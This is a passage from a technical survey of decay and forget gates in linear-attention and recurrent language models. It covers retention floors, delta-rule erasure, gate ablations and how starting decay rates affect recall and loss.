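where the layer computes g from the token, b is a learned bias for each channel, and A_log is a learned number for each head. The softplus has no upper limit, so α can come arbitrarily close to 0. In the version that *Super Apriel* (2026) uses, a layer has 32 heads with 128 key channels each, and a small two-step projection computes all 4,096 retention factors for every token.

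KDA sets the strength of its write with β_t, which is separate from its decay gate and unrelated to HGRN2's floor. As *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out, β_t controls both how much of the old value KDA removes under the current key and how much of the new value it writes.

Vector decay also changes the keys under which a head has stored values, because the head's channels fade at different speeds. Suppose a head keeps 99% of its first row and 50% of its second row at each token, and stores a value under the key (0.6, 0.8). After ten tokens, the remaining key is about (0.54, 0.0008). A query with the original key now returns 33% of the value, while the query (1, 0) returns 54%. To keep an association for a long time, the model must learn to place its key mostly in slow channels. Scalar decay would weaken the association without changing the direction of its key.

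Vector decay seems worth this complication, although the gain is modest at larger scales. In small experiments, Yang and colleagues found that a scalar gate computed from the text performed substantially better than RetNet's constant decay, and that a separate gate for each key channel performed better still. Decaying the value channels at different speeds as well helped only marginally. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02, or perplexity by about 2%.

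The table sets out the properties of these models, with RetNet and the Mamba models for comparison.

| Model | Scalar or vector | Fixed or computed from the input | Smallest reachable α | Writing tied to forgetting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | scalar | fixed by the designers | 0.969 (fastest head) | no |
| Mamba | vector (one per state entry) | computed | approaches 0 | yes, through Δ |
| Mamba-2 | scalar | computed | approaches 0 | yes, through Δ |
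| RWKV-4 | vector | fixed after training | approaches 0 | no |
| RWKV-5 | vector | fixed after training | approaches 0 | no |
| RWKV-6 | vector | computed | approaches 0 | no |
| RWKV-7 | vector | computed | 0.545 | no |
| Gated linear attention | vector | computed | approaches 0 (0.535 at z = −10) | no |
| HGRN2 | vector | computed | learned β, from 0 in the first layer upwards | yes, the key is 1 − α |
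| KDA in Kimi Linear | vector | computed | approaches 0 | no |
| KDA in Kimi K3 | vector | computed | 0.0067 | no |

### Why strong forgetting causes numerical trouble

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a floor on its decay because of how these models are trained on GPUs. RWKV-7 and HGRN2 have floors for other reasons.

Training programs split the text into chunks and compute all the interactions within a chunk as one matrix multiplication, because updating the state one token at a time would leave most of a GPU idle. Within a chunk, the cumulative retention from token s to token t is b_t/b_s, where b is the running product of the retention factors since the start of the chunk.

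With scalar decay, this ratio is a single number for each pair of tokens, so the program can first multiply all the queries by all the keys and then scale each result by its ratio. It can compute the ratio safely as exp(log b_t − log b_s), which never exceeds 1.

With vector decay, each channel has a different ratio, so the scaling has to happen inside the dot product. To keep the computation a matrix multiplication, the program must split the ratio, multiplying the query by b_t and dividing the key by b_s. These two factors can be too small or too large to represent even when the ratio is not. For example, if a channel has a retention factor of 0.1 at every token, a write from token 49 reaches token 50 with a weight of 0.1, but the program computes this weight as 10^(−50) times 10^49. In standard 32-bit floating point, which only goes up to about 3 × 10^38, the first factor underflows to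 zero, the second overflows to infinity, and their product is undefined.

Yang and colleagues dealt with this by cutting each chunk into smaller tiles. For a query and a key in different tiles, the program computes the decay from the key to the end of its tile and from the start of the query's tile to the query. These decay factors are all at most 1, so the program avoids dividing by a tiny number. For tokens in the same tile, it subtracts logarithms separately for each channel, which is safe but slow because it cannot use the GPU's fast matrix hardware. Kimi Linear also needed a slow path for these tiles.

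Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on Moonshot's technical report, explain how K3 avoids the slow path. Its gate replaces the unlimited softplus with a sigmoid multiplied by −5:

log α = −5 × σ(u)

The input u depends on the token. Since the logarithm of the retention factor never falls below −5, the factor itself never falls below e^(−5) ≈ 0.0067. Over a tile of 16 tokens, the logarithms sum to at least −80, so dividing by the cumulative retention multiplies a key by at most e^80, or about 6 × 10^34. This fits into BF16, a 16-bit format with nearly the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the program can process every tile with fast matrix multiplications. A tile of 18 tokens could exceed that range.

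According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot's released configuration file for K3 sets the gate's lower bound to −5.0 and lists 69 KDA layers. The GPU program that Chen, Li and colleagues released for these layers in *FlashKDA* (2026) accepts any bound between −5 and 0.

### What a lower bound costs

A model cannot completely clear a channel with a floor in one token. At the start of an unrelated document, K3 can reduce a channel's old content to 0.67% with the first token and to less than 0.005% with the second, which is negligible for most purposes. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes the consequences of the bound as purely a matter of engineering, which seems fair for a floor this low.

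RWKV-7's floor is much more restrictive. At least 54.5% of the old content remains after one token, and decay alone takes at least eight tokens to reduce it below 1%. In the HGRN2 example with a floor of 0.958, this would take 109 tokens. The state would therefore still contain much of the old document when the model reads the first words of a new one.

The models have ways to soften this. RWKV-7 can remove the content under one key at each token, in addition to the decay. It also normalises each head's output, so the output depends on the strength of old content relative to new, not on the overall size of the state. A few strong writes can therefore outweigh old content without erasing it. HGRN2 is less able to do this because its floor also limits the strength of each write.

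The floor can also limit what a model can compute. Peng and colleagues proved that four layers of RWKV-7 can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. Some steps of the proof use a retention factor of 1/2, just below the minimum of 0.545 that the model's formula allows, so the model can only approximate those steps as constructed. The restriction evidently did little harm on ordinary text, since accuracy improved when the range became smaller. Language models may rarely need to empty a channel within a single token, at least when they can replace its contents in other ways.

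## Decaying the whole state and erasing a single association

Decay weakens everything it multiplies, whereas the delta rule, which Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and RWKV-7 use alongside it, can remove a single association.

### Three ways to remove an old value

Suppose a head with two key channels stores the value (10, 0) under the key a = (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 10) under the key b = (0.8, −0.6). The keys are orthogonal and have length 1, so querying the state with either key returns its value exactly. Both keys use both channels, so the rows of the state, (6, 8) and (8, −6), mix the two values. The value under a then goes out of date, and the layer should remove it before writing a new one.

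| Operation on the old state | Answer for a (ideally (0, 0)) | Answer for b (ideally (0, 10)) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Scalar decay, α = 0.36 | (3.6, 0) | (0, 3.6) |
| Vector decay, α = (1, 0) | (3.6, 4.8) | (4.8, 6.4) |
| Delta rule at full strength | (0, 0) | (0, 10) |

Scalar decay can't remove 64% of the old value under a without also removing 64% of the value under b.

Vector decay can do a little better by clearing the second channel, which carries more of a than of b. This removes as much of a's value and only 36% of b's. But each key now also returns part of the other key's value, because the remaining parts of the two keys point in the same direction. If the keys had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), clearing one channel would have erased one association and spared the other. Vector decay can therefore erase a single association only if no other association uses its channels.

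The delta rule solves the problem in three steps. The layer reads the value that the state currently returns for the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes the difference under the key with a strength β:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}^T k_t)^T

Rearranging the terms shows what happens to the old state:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_t^T

Here I is the identity matrix. For a key of length 1, the matrix in brackets multiplies the content in the key's direction by 1 − β and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Clearing the second channel is the special case with the key (0, 1) and β = 1. Vector decay can erase only along the channels, which are the same for every token, while the delta rule erases along the direction of each token's key.

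The delta rule's selectivity also depends on how much the keys overlap. If a token's key is (0, 1), it overlaps with both a and b, so erasing along it would cause the same damage as in the third row of the table.

DeltaNet, the linear attention model that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber built on this rule in 2021, has no decay. Its update is one step of gradient descent on the square of the error, which is the difference between the value the state returns for the key and the value it should return. *One Token, Many Lessons* shows that a fraction 1 − β‖k‖² of the error remains after the update, where ‖k‖ is the length of the key. With β = 0.5 and a key of length 1, half of the error remains after one token and a quarter after a second identical one. Plain linear attention would add the same value twice. Repetitive text therefore adds little to a delta-rule state once the state has stored its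 associations, which matters for interpreting passkey tests.

### Why models keep decay as well

The delta rule erases only in the directions of the keys that arrive. If no later key overlaps with b, the value stored under b stays at full strength for the rest of the text, even if it is no longer useful. Each token can clear at most one direction, so emptying a head with 128 key channels takes at least 128 tokens with suitable keys, while a retention factor near 0 empties it in one token.

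*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) therefore combined the two in a model called Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies the old state by α_t(I − β_t k_t k_t^T). The model follows the pure delta rule when α is 1 and clears the head's old state when α is close to 0. In the example, α = 0.9 and β = 1 would remove the value under a completely and leave 90% of the value under b.

Their retrieval tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models show why decay and erasure are both useful. The model has to find a number or a 36-character identifier in a long text.

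| Test | DeltaNet (delta rule only) | Mamba-2 (decay only) | Gated DeltaNet (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repetitive filler, 8K tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in essays, 4K tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Identifier in essays, 2K tokens | 47.0% | 47.6% | 84.2% |

DeltaNet does best in the repetitive filler, probably because the filler gives it little new to write and no decay weakens the stored number. Essays keep bringing new associations, and DeltaNet has no quick way to clear the old ones. Decay lowers Gated DeltaNet's score by a few points in the filler but helps it greatly in the essays. *Linear Attention Architectures* identifies the same trade-off in the equations, where decay gives the model a direct way to clear its memory but makes its update less selective than DeltaNet's.

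### Separate control of erasing and writing

DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA use a single β for both erasing and writing. This works well when a new fact replaces an earlier one. But if a text gives a second telephone number for the same person, the layer should add the new number and keep the first. Gated DeltaNet-2 and RWKV-7 loosen the link between erasing and writing in different ways. The table gives all the updates in one notation, without the time index.

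| Model | The old state is multiplied by | The layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | I − β k k^T | β k v^T |
| Gated DeltaNet | α (I − β k k^T) | β k v^T |
| KDA | (I − β k k^T) diag(α) | β k v^T |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | (I − k (b ⊙ k)^T) diag(α) | k (w ⊙ v)^T |
| RWKV-7 | diag(α) − (a ⊙ κ) κ^T | k̃ v^T |

In Gated DeltaNet-2, the erase gate b has one number for each key channel, and the write gate w has one for each value channel. The layer computes both from the token. It first applies the decay, then reads the old value with the key multiplied entrywise by b, subtracts this value, and writes the new value multiplied entrywise by w. It adds a value without erasing anything when b is 0 and w is 1, and deletes a value without writing a new one when b is 1 and w is 0. If every entry of both gates equals β, the update is the same as KDA's.

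RWKV-7 reads and erases under a removal key κ and writes under a replacement key k̃. The vector a, computed from the token, sets how much the layer removes in each channel. Both keys come from the same projection of the token. To get the removal key, the layer multiplies each channel of this projection by a trained constant and rescales the result to length 1. Peng and colleagues report that these constants range from about −5.3 to 9.4 in the released models. The layer can therefore erase in one direction and write in another, but it can't set the two directions freely for each token, because the constants are the same for every token.

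RWKV-7 also subtracts what the state held before the decay, while Gated DeltaNet-2 subtracts what is left after it. If every channel in RWKV-7 has a retention factor of 0.6 and a is close to 1, the old content under the removal key ends up with a weight of about −0.4. This goes beyond erasing the content and reverses its sign. Reversals can help a model track things that switch back and forth, but Peng and colleagues allowed only part of the possible negative range because training became unstable.

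### What the delta correction adds

Gated DeltaNet-2 has more gates than KDA, so a better score does not show that erasing by key caused the improvement. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore trained a control without the delta correction. It has the same state size, parameter count and training recipe, and it still decays each channel separately. But it adds new values without first subtracting the old ones, and it uses the erase gate to weight the query instead. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

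| Variant | Number in essays, 4K tokens | Identifier in essays, 2K tokens | One of several keys, 4K tokens | Average recall on real documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gated DeltaNet-2 | 93.0% | 89.8% | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| Erase gate averaged over its channels | 90.6% | 71.4% | 30.6% | 28.9% |
| No delta correction | 85.4% | 72.1% | 30.9% | 29.1% |

The correction adds 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 points on the three needle tests, but it lowers perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.28 to 15.90 and raises recall on real documents by only 0.8 points. It thus seems to matter most when the model has to keep an exact item in a text apart from many others.

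The variant in the middle row keeps the correction but uses one erase strength for all the channels of a head. It does no better than the control on the last two needle tests. Erasing by key evidently isn't enough for these tests, and the model also needs to select which channels of the key to erase.

### Freezing the erase and write gates

The control shows what a model loses if it never learns to erase by key, but not how much a trained model relies on changing its gates from token to token. *Muir* (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026) tests that reliance in two models with 834 million parameters each, Gated DeltaNet-2 and the paper's own model, also called Muir. Muir has the same state update as Gated DeltaNet-2, but it computes its gates with fewer parameters, uses the saved parameters to widen the feed-forward layers, and weights the channels of the query before reading from the state.

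They replaced a gate's values with their average in each channel, in all layers at once and without retraining. In other runs, they raised or lowered the number from which the model computes the erase gate. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, first for Gated DeltaNet-2 and then for Muir. An increase of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%.

| Change | All tokens | Tokens 1–16 | Tokens 17–256 | Tokens 257–4,096 |
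|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write gate held at its average | 0.833 / 0.385 | 0.580 / 0.253 | 0.952 / 0.488 | 0.826 / 0.379 |
| Erase gate held at its average | 0.057 / 0.027 | 0.015 / 0.007 | 0.052 / 0.032 | 0.058 / 0.026 |
| Erase gate shifted down by 1 | 0.044 / 0.031 | 0.015 / 0.011 | 0.037 / 0.031 | 0.044 / 0.031 |
| Erase gate shifted down by 0.5 | 0.008 / 0.008 | 0.003 / 0.005 | 0.002 / 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.008 |
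| Erase gate shifted up by 0.5 | 0.016 / 0.008 | 0.004 / −0.003 | 0.022 / 0.007 | 0.015 / 0.008 |

Freezing the write gate more than doubles the perplexity of Gated DeltaNet-2, while freezing the erase gate raises it by about 6%. In both models, freezing the write gate increases loss 14.5 times as much as freezing the erase gate. Because a frozen erase gate still erases at nearly the usual average strength, the experiment shows that the exact timing of erasure matters little for average loss. It does not show that the model could do without erasure.

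The keys partly explain this. In a smaller Gated DeltaNet-2 with 166 million parameters, a typical key concentrates on the equivalent of only 7.4 of its 128 channels. Changing the erase gate has almost no effect in the other channels, or in rows of the state that are still nearly empty. The write gate, by contrast, scales the new value at every token, whatever the state contains. Concentrated keys also help vector decay act on associations separately, but a head could hold only about 17 such keys without any of them sharing channels.

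Erasure matters least for the first 16 tokens, when the state contains little to erase. Gangavarapu and colleagues conclude that weaker erasure leaves more interference at all positions, while stronger erasure mainly harms later tokens by overwriting stored context. The results for the first 16 tokens fit this conclusion, since stronger erasure changes their loss by no more than the noise. Beyond those tokens, the harm does not clearly grow with position, and in Gated DeltaNet-2 it is, if anything, larger for tokens 17 to 256 than for later ones.

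In a 406-million-parameter Muir model, Gangavarapu and colleagues simplified one gate, without freezing it, by cutting the number of independent directions in its projection from 128 to 64. This raised the loss by at most 0.0006 nats for the decay and erase gates, compared with 0.0064 nats for the write gate. The decay gate therefore seems to need only a fairly coarse summary of the token.

### Slow channels dominate what the model reads

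Vector decay has a side effect that erasure only partly corrects. A row of the state that decays slowly accumulates many more writes than one that decays quickly. Gangavarapu and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the average squared size of row j in the long run:

m_j = c_j σ² / (1 − λ_j + 2 λ_j b_j c_j)

Here c_j is the average squared key entry in the channel, σ² is the average squared size of the written values, λ_j is the average squared retention factor, and b_j is the average erase strength. The term 1 − λ_j is the loss through decay, and 2 λ_j b_j c_j is the loss through erasure.

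Without erasure, a row with a retention factor of 0.999 would have about 95 times the squared size of a row with 0.9, if both receive equal writes. With an erase strength of 0.78 and keys spread evenly over 128 channels, the ratio falls to 14. The measured spread is similar in a trained Gated DeltaNet-2 with 1.34 billion parameters, where a row at the 90th percentile in a typical head has 14.7 times the squared size of one at the 10th.

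This matters because a reading is the sum of all the rows, each multiplied by one entry of the query. The large, slow rows dominate the sum, and most of their content is unrelated to the query. Gated DeltaNet-2 can limit this interference by erasing more at every write, but heavier erasure also weakens older associations, so a slow channel meant to extend memory can indirectly shorten it.

Muir deals with the problem when reading from the state. It multiplies each entry of the query by a weight, which is either a trained constant for that channel or that constant times a number computed from the current token. The best weights depend on how far back the item being retrieved is. The slow rows are full of old content, so the model should turn them down when the item is recent, but it has to rely on them when the item is distant because it has decayed from the fast rows.

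Constant weights have to be a compromise between weighting all rows equally and fully correcting for their size. In a trained 166-million-parameter model, a row ten times as large as another typically received about 45% as much weight. Giving all rows equal weight raised the loss by 0.10 nats. Weighting them by the inverse of their size, so that all rows count equally, raised it by 0.31 nats, because this amplifies fast-decaying rows that no longer hold the information the query is meant to retrieve.

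Muir also erases less than Gated DeltaNet-2. At 1.34 billion parameters, with weights computed from the token, its average erase strength was 0.65, compared with 0.78. Half of what Muir read came from the most recent 79 tokens, compared with the most recent 49 for Gated DeltaNet-2.

### A passkey after a million tokens

The effect is clearest in passkey retrieval. Gangavarapu and colleagues trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on sequences of 4,096 tokens and tested them on texts of up to a million tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 failed beyond 4K to 8K tokens. Muir with constant weights found 90.0% of the passkeys at a million tokens. Brief further training on 64K-token sequences raised this to 99.4%.

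Reweighting explains only part of this improvement. Muir without reweighting worked up to about 32K tokens before it began to miss early passkeys, so its other changes, such as the simpler erase gate, must account for the first part of the gain. The version that computes its weights from the token also got worse at 64K tokens and beyond. Gangavarapu and colleagues attribute this to its smaller write gate, which they halved to make room for the extra weights.

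A passkey test also measures recall of only one item at one distance, and its filler gives a delta-rule model little new to store. Passing it still requires very slow decay. Even a constant retention factor of 0.99999 would leave less than 0.005% of a write after a million tokens, so some channels probably hold their content almost perfectly while the model reads filler.

The model with the best passkey score did much worse when it had to retrieve several items. In two tests with texts of 1,000 tokens, one task was to recall four values stored under one key, and the other was to follow a chain of five variables, each defined by the one before.

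| Model | Four values under one key | Chain of five variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 65.1% | 47.7% |
| Muir, constant weights | 57.4% | 19.0% |
| Muir, weights computed from the token | 86.2% | 60.0% |

With constant weights, the loss on continuous text also drifted upward beyond 32K tokens as the slow rows kept growing. The further training on 64K-token sequences removed this drift. With weights computed from the token, Muir had the lowest perplexity of the tested models on streams of up to 10 million tokens, even without the extra training.

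The test with four values under one key is hard for any delta-rule model, because each new value tends to erase the earlier ones. In texts of 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 recalled the newest value 80.6% of the time and the oldest 10.6%. The oldest value is also the furthest away, so erasure may not explain the whole difference. Muir with weights computed from the token erases less and had a smaller gap, recalling the newest value 73.6% of the time and the oldest 18.2%.

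## The retention factors that training produces

A forget gate's formula limits which retention factors a model can reach, and training determines which of them it uses. In 2025, Qin and colleagues trained language models that differed only in their decay, then measured their retention factors.

### One model with different gates

The models had 160 million, 410 million or 1.45 billion parameters and were trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Four of the gates came from Mamba-2, gated linear attention, HGRN2 and LightNet (a model that derives its retention factor from a running sum over the text so far). Each gate had a scalar and a vector version. All the models wrote new values independently of the decay, so "Mamba-2" here means only Mamba-2's decay formula, without its link between forgetting and writing.

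Two other models used decay that does not depend on the text. TNL, like RetNet, gives each head a constant retention factor chosen by its designers. The learned version of TNL starts from the same constants, but training can change them. The table shows the losses at 1.45 billion parameters. A difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to a difference of about 1% in perplexity.

| Decay | Computed from the text? | Loss, vector | Loss, scalar |
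|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | yes | 2.513 | 2.529 |
| HGRN2 | yes | 2.526 | 2.541 |
| Gated linear attention | yes | 2.530 | 2.550 |
| LightNet | yes | 2.561 | 2.574 |
| TNL, learned constants | no | – | 2.545 |
| TNL, fixed constants | no | – | 2.552 |

A Transformer of the same size had a loss of 2.520, slightly worse than the best recurrent model. Vector decay beat scalar decay with every gate.

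In another set of runs, Qin and colleagues replaced the key with 1 − α, as the original HGRN2 does. The loss barely changed with HGRN2's gate (2.529) but rose to 2.583 with gated linear attention's gate. HGRN2's advantage over gated linear attention probably comes from its gate, not from using 1 − α as the key.

One result is easy to misread. Removing Δ from Mamba-2's gate raised the loss from 2.513 to 2.585, which looks like evidence for computing the decay from the text. But Δ in this study is not Mamba's step size. The study writes the gate as

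α_t = σ(−f_t − Δ)^exp(A)

where the model computes f_t from the current token, while Δ is a learned bias that is the same for every token. The gate without Δ still responds to the text.

Removing the bias probably hurts because the gate then starts out keeping too little of the state. If f_t is near 0 and the exponent is 8, a typical starting value in Mamba-2's code, the gate without a bias keeps only 0.5^8, or 0.4%, of the state at each token. Removing the exponent as well raises this to 50%, and that model's loss was only 2.526. With the bias, the exponent made no difference to the loss.

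### What a median of 0.8 means

Qin and colleagues ran the trained models on 2,048-token passages of Shakespeare and took the median retention factor in each layer. With Mamba-2's gate, the medians cluster around 0.8 and never fall below 0.6. TNL's learned constants are also around 0.8. With the gates of HGRN2 and gated linear attention, some layers have medians near 0.2, while LightNet's medians are close to 1.

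A constant retention factor of 0.8 gives a half-life of about 3 tokens, and one of 0.2 gives less than half a token. A model with a median this low can still use a long text if some of its channels have factors much closer to 1. For example, if a layer has 60 channels at 0.8, 30 at 0.97 and 10 at 0.9995, its median is 0.8, but the 10 channels at 0.9995 still hold 61% of a write after 1,000 tokens.

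A median can also overstate memory. If a channel has a retention factor of 0.999 at 99 tokens out of 100 and 0.01 at the other, the median gives a half-life of 693 tokens, but the channel's content halves about every 15 tokens on average. The average logarithm of the retention factor is a better measure because it includes the rare large losses.

*GateSight* (Li, Lou and Li, 2026) used this average to measure half-lives in Qwen3.8-27B, which has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 full-attention layers. The median half-life across its 2,304 recurrent heads was about 24 tokens, but 293 heads had half-lives of at least 1,000. The documents were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, so the longest half-lives are extrapolated from the rate of decay within a document.

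The text had little influence on which heads were slow. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by half-life in different documents, and the rankings from two documents usually had a correlation of at least 0.99. They could predict most of the ranking from the model's weights alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports a similar division in a much smaller memory with 15 heads of the same design. Its figures, converted to half-lives, show that six heads lose half of a write within about 2 tokens, while the other nine take between 3 and 223 tokens. The paper concludes that training separates the heads because both timescales are useful. Even in models trained to copy text, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found half-lives below one token in 31% to 44% of key channels.

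### Fast decay tells the model about order

Besides clearing space, fast channels give a layer information about token order, most clearly for recent tokens. Without decay, the state is a plain sum of writes, so swapping two earlier writes leaves it unchanged. With a retention factor of 0.8, a write from one token ago has a weight of 0.8 and a write from two tokens ago has a weight of 0.64, so swapping them changes the state.

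Transformers usually get information about order from a position encoding such as RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If decay already supplies this information, adding RoPE should help little. In the scalar-decay models of Qin and colleagues, adding RoPE changed the loss with Mamba-2's gate from 2.529 to 2.531. With LightNet, which has little decay, it lowered the loss by 0.030 at 410 million parameters, but by only 0.004 at 1.45 billion. With gated linear attention, it lowered the loss slightly at 410 million parameters but raised it by 0.030 at 1.45 billion.

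*Demystify Mamba in Vision* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of image recognition, tested the reverse substitution, replacing the forget gate with position encodings. Adding a forget gate to linear attention raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, from 77.6% to 78.4%. With position encodings instead, accuracy was between 80.0% and 81.7%, and the model ran faster. The forget gate's average retention factor was about 0.2 in the early layers and 0.6 to 0.8 in the deeper ones.

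A language model may not be able to replace its forget gate in the same way. An image has no natural reading order, but the gate forced the model to process image patches in sequence, so each patch could use only the patches before it. Han and colleagues attribute the better results to removing this restriction, but a model that predicts the next token has to keep it. Decay can also limit a vision model's range. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) reports that responses became more local in images with 4,096 patches.

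A layer needs both slow and fast channels. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained small models that mixed decaying linear layers with full attention and had no position encoding. Layers whose channels all started with fast decay tracked token order but had no memory, and the reverse was true when all channels started with slow decay. The researchers therefore spread the starting retention factors from about 0.78 to 0.999, giving half-lives of about 3 to 693 tokens.

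Even with this spread, the models did not learn to retrieve. At the training length of 96 tokens, they answered 6% of questions correctly, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a delta rule. Their experience illustrates why the starting rates should vary, but it is not evidence that varying them improves recall.

### Starting values persist

Qin and colleagues tested the starting value more directly with a simple gate, α_t = σ(f_t + Δ). They chose the initial bias Δ so that the typical retention factor at the start of training was 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. At 410 million parameters, the losses were 2.727, 2.722, 2.716 and 2.711, so each increase in the initial retention factor lowered the loss. At 160 million parameters, 0.95 and 0.99 gave nearly the same loss.

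A higher starting value also led to a higher median after training, though most layers ended below their starting value. A trained model's medians therefore depend on both the training text and the starting value.

The starting value matters with the delta rule too. Qin and colleagues trained delta-rule models with no decay and with the scalar and vector forms of the simple gate, and the table gives their losses at 1.45 billion parameters. The "low start" column contains the runs that the study marks with a starting value of 0. This probably means a bias of 0 and a retention factor near 0.5, since a true starting value of 0 would require an infinitely negative bias.

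| Decay added to the delta rule | Low start | Start at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.591 | 2.591 |
| Scalar | 2.523 | 2.507 |
| Vector | 2.508 | 2.498 |

The run without decay has no starting value, so the same loss appears in both columns. Adding decay lowers perplexity by 7% to 9%, so general forgetting still helps even when the model can remove individual associations. Scalar decay with a high starting value performs as well as vector decay with a low one, so the starting value matters about as much as the choice between scalar and vector decay.

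Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, compared the decay parameters of a Gated DeltaNet with about 100 million parameters before and after training on 5 billion tokens. The values before and after training had a correlation of 0.93 for the parameter that sets each head's decay rate and 0.94 for the bias. A high correlation allows all the values to shift together, so this result is compatible with the falling medians in the other study. But a head that starts with slower decay than its neighbours usually keeps it, so the two groups of heads in the single-layer model may result partly from their starting values, even if all the heads have the same design.

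*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why training does not correct a poor start, using a simplified model with one head. The items and their usual labels are fixed, but some labels are flipped at random in each text, and the model must report the label given in the text. It can do fairly well by memorising the usual labels in its weights, but to answer every question correctly, it has to retrieve the label from its state.

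Decay weakens the signal for learning to retrieve, because the label's contribution is scaled down by the cumulative retention between the label and the query. Tong and colleagues calculate that memorising grows faster than retrieval at the start of training if the cumulative retention is below about √((1 − 2ε)/P), where P is the number of items and ε is the share of flipped labels. With 100 items and 10% flipped labels, this threshold is about 0.09. Cumulative retention falls below it after 11 tokens with a retention factor of 0.8, and after about 240 tokens with a factor of 0.99. The model eventually learns to retrieve, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the distance to the label.

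In a more realistic test, Tong and colleagues changed the gating of pretrained Mamba models before fine-tuning them to choose among tools described in the prompt. The change could raise or lower the hallucination rate, and weakening the gating sometimes improved the results. Pretraining evidently does not always find the best decay for tasks that depend on the prompt.

Retention factors can start too close to 1. *Naju* (2026), which varied the starting bias of a separate forget gate, suggests that a nearly lossless start can make early training less reliable. Long texts also require some decay to limit interference.

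### Spreading the starting rates

A model can give its heads different decay rates instead of relying on one compromise value. Cao (2026), in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, argues that random starting rates waste capacity because some fall too close together. By Cao's measure, two channels with half-lives of 100 and 110 tokens overlap by 99.9%, compared with 57% for half-lives of 100 and 1,000 tokens.

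Cao recommends geometric spacing, in which each half-life is a constant multiple of the one before. Cao assumes that each doubling of the distance adds roughly the same amount of useful information about the next token. Geometric spacing then gives each doubling about the same number of channels, while evenly spaced rates cover some distances much better than others.

Feng and colleagues combined this spacing with an adjustment to how strongly the gates in different layers respond to their input. In their Gated DeltaNet, the six heads of each layer started with half-lives from 0.7 to about 2,800 tokens. They compared this scheme with the usual random start in five architectures of about 100 million parameters. The retrieval scores are averages over 11 tests, in which the model must find an item in a text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

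| Model | Retrieval, usual start | Retrieval, new start | Perplexity, usual start | Perplexity, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 30.4% | 44.4% | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| KDA | 26.4% | 43.1% | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 30.3% | 43.7% | 41.1 | 40.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.0% | 24.4% | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| RWKV-7 | 23.9% | 29.2% | 43.3 | 44.8 |

Retrieval improved by 5 to 17 points, while perplexity changed little and even became slightly worse in three of the five models.

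The size of the gain is uncertain because the retrieval scores are erratic. Gated DeltaNet with the usual start scored 20% on one test at 1,000 tokens and 42% on the same test at 2,000, although the longer text should be harder. Twelve variations on the new scheme averaged between 23% and 33% in this model, close to the usual start or below it, so the chosen version may have benefited from luck. But all five architectures improved, so luck probably does not explain the whole effect. On retrieval from real documents, the new start made little difference, but all the models scored only 4% to 6%, too low for a useful comparison.

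### Is the range more important than the input?

Qin and colleagues concluded that the range of the retention factors matters more than whether they depend on the input, and that medians around 0.8 work best. Their losses give the first claim some support. TNL with learned constants does slightly better than the scalar version of gated linear attention, whose retention factors depend on the input. Mamba-2's gate without its bias also depends on the input but does worse than either version of TNL, so a bad range can outweigh the benefit of input dependence.

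But computing decay from the input still gives a lower loss than using learned constants in a good range. TNL's learned constants have medians around the recommended 0.8, yet at the largest model size their loss is 0.016 higher than that of Mamba-2's scalar gate. This gap equals the difference between scalar and vector decay with Mamba-2's gate at that size. The gap between TNL and Mamba-2's scalar gate is 0.014 at 410 million parameters and 0.010 at 160 million.

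The second claim is weaker. With the simple gate, starting at 0.95 gave a lower loss than starting at 0.8 at all three sizes, and it also produced higher medians after training. LightNet's poor results do not show that values near 1 are harmful in themselves, since TNL has a lower loss and its fixed constants are also very close to 1. Several good models in this study have a median of 0.8, but that does not make it a target for designers.

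A more basic problem is that the evidence is mainly the average loss on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which, like perplexity, can hide differences in recall. A gate that responds to the text should help most when a model has to retain a particular fact through a long stretch of irrelevant material, but few predictions depend on this. In the retrieval results of Feng and colleagues, for example, their models recalled much more at almost the same perplexity.

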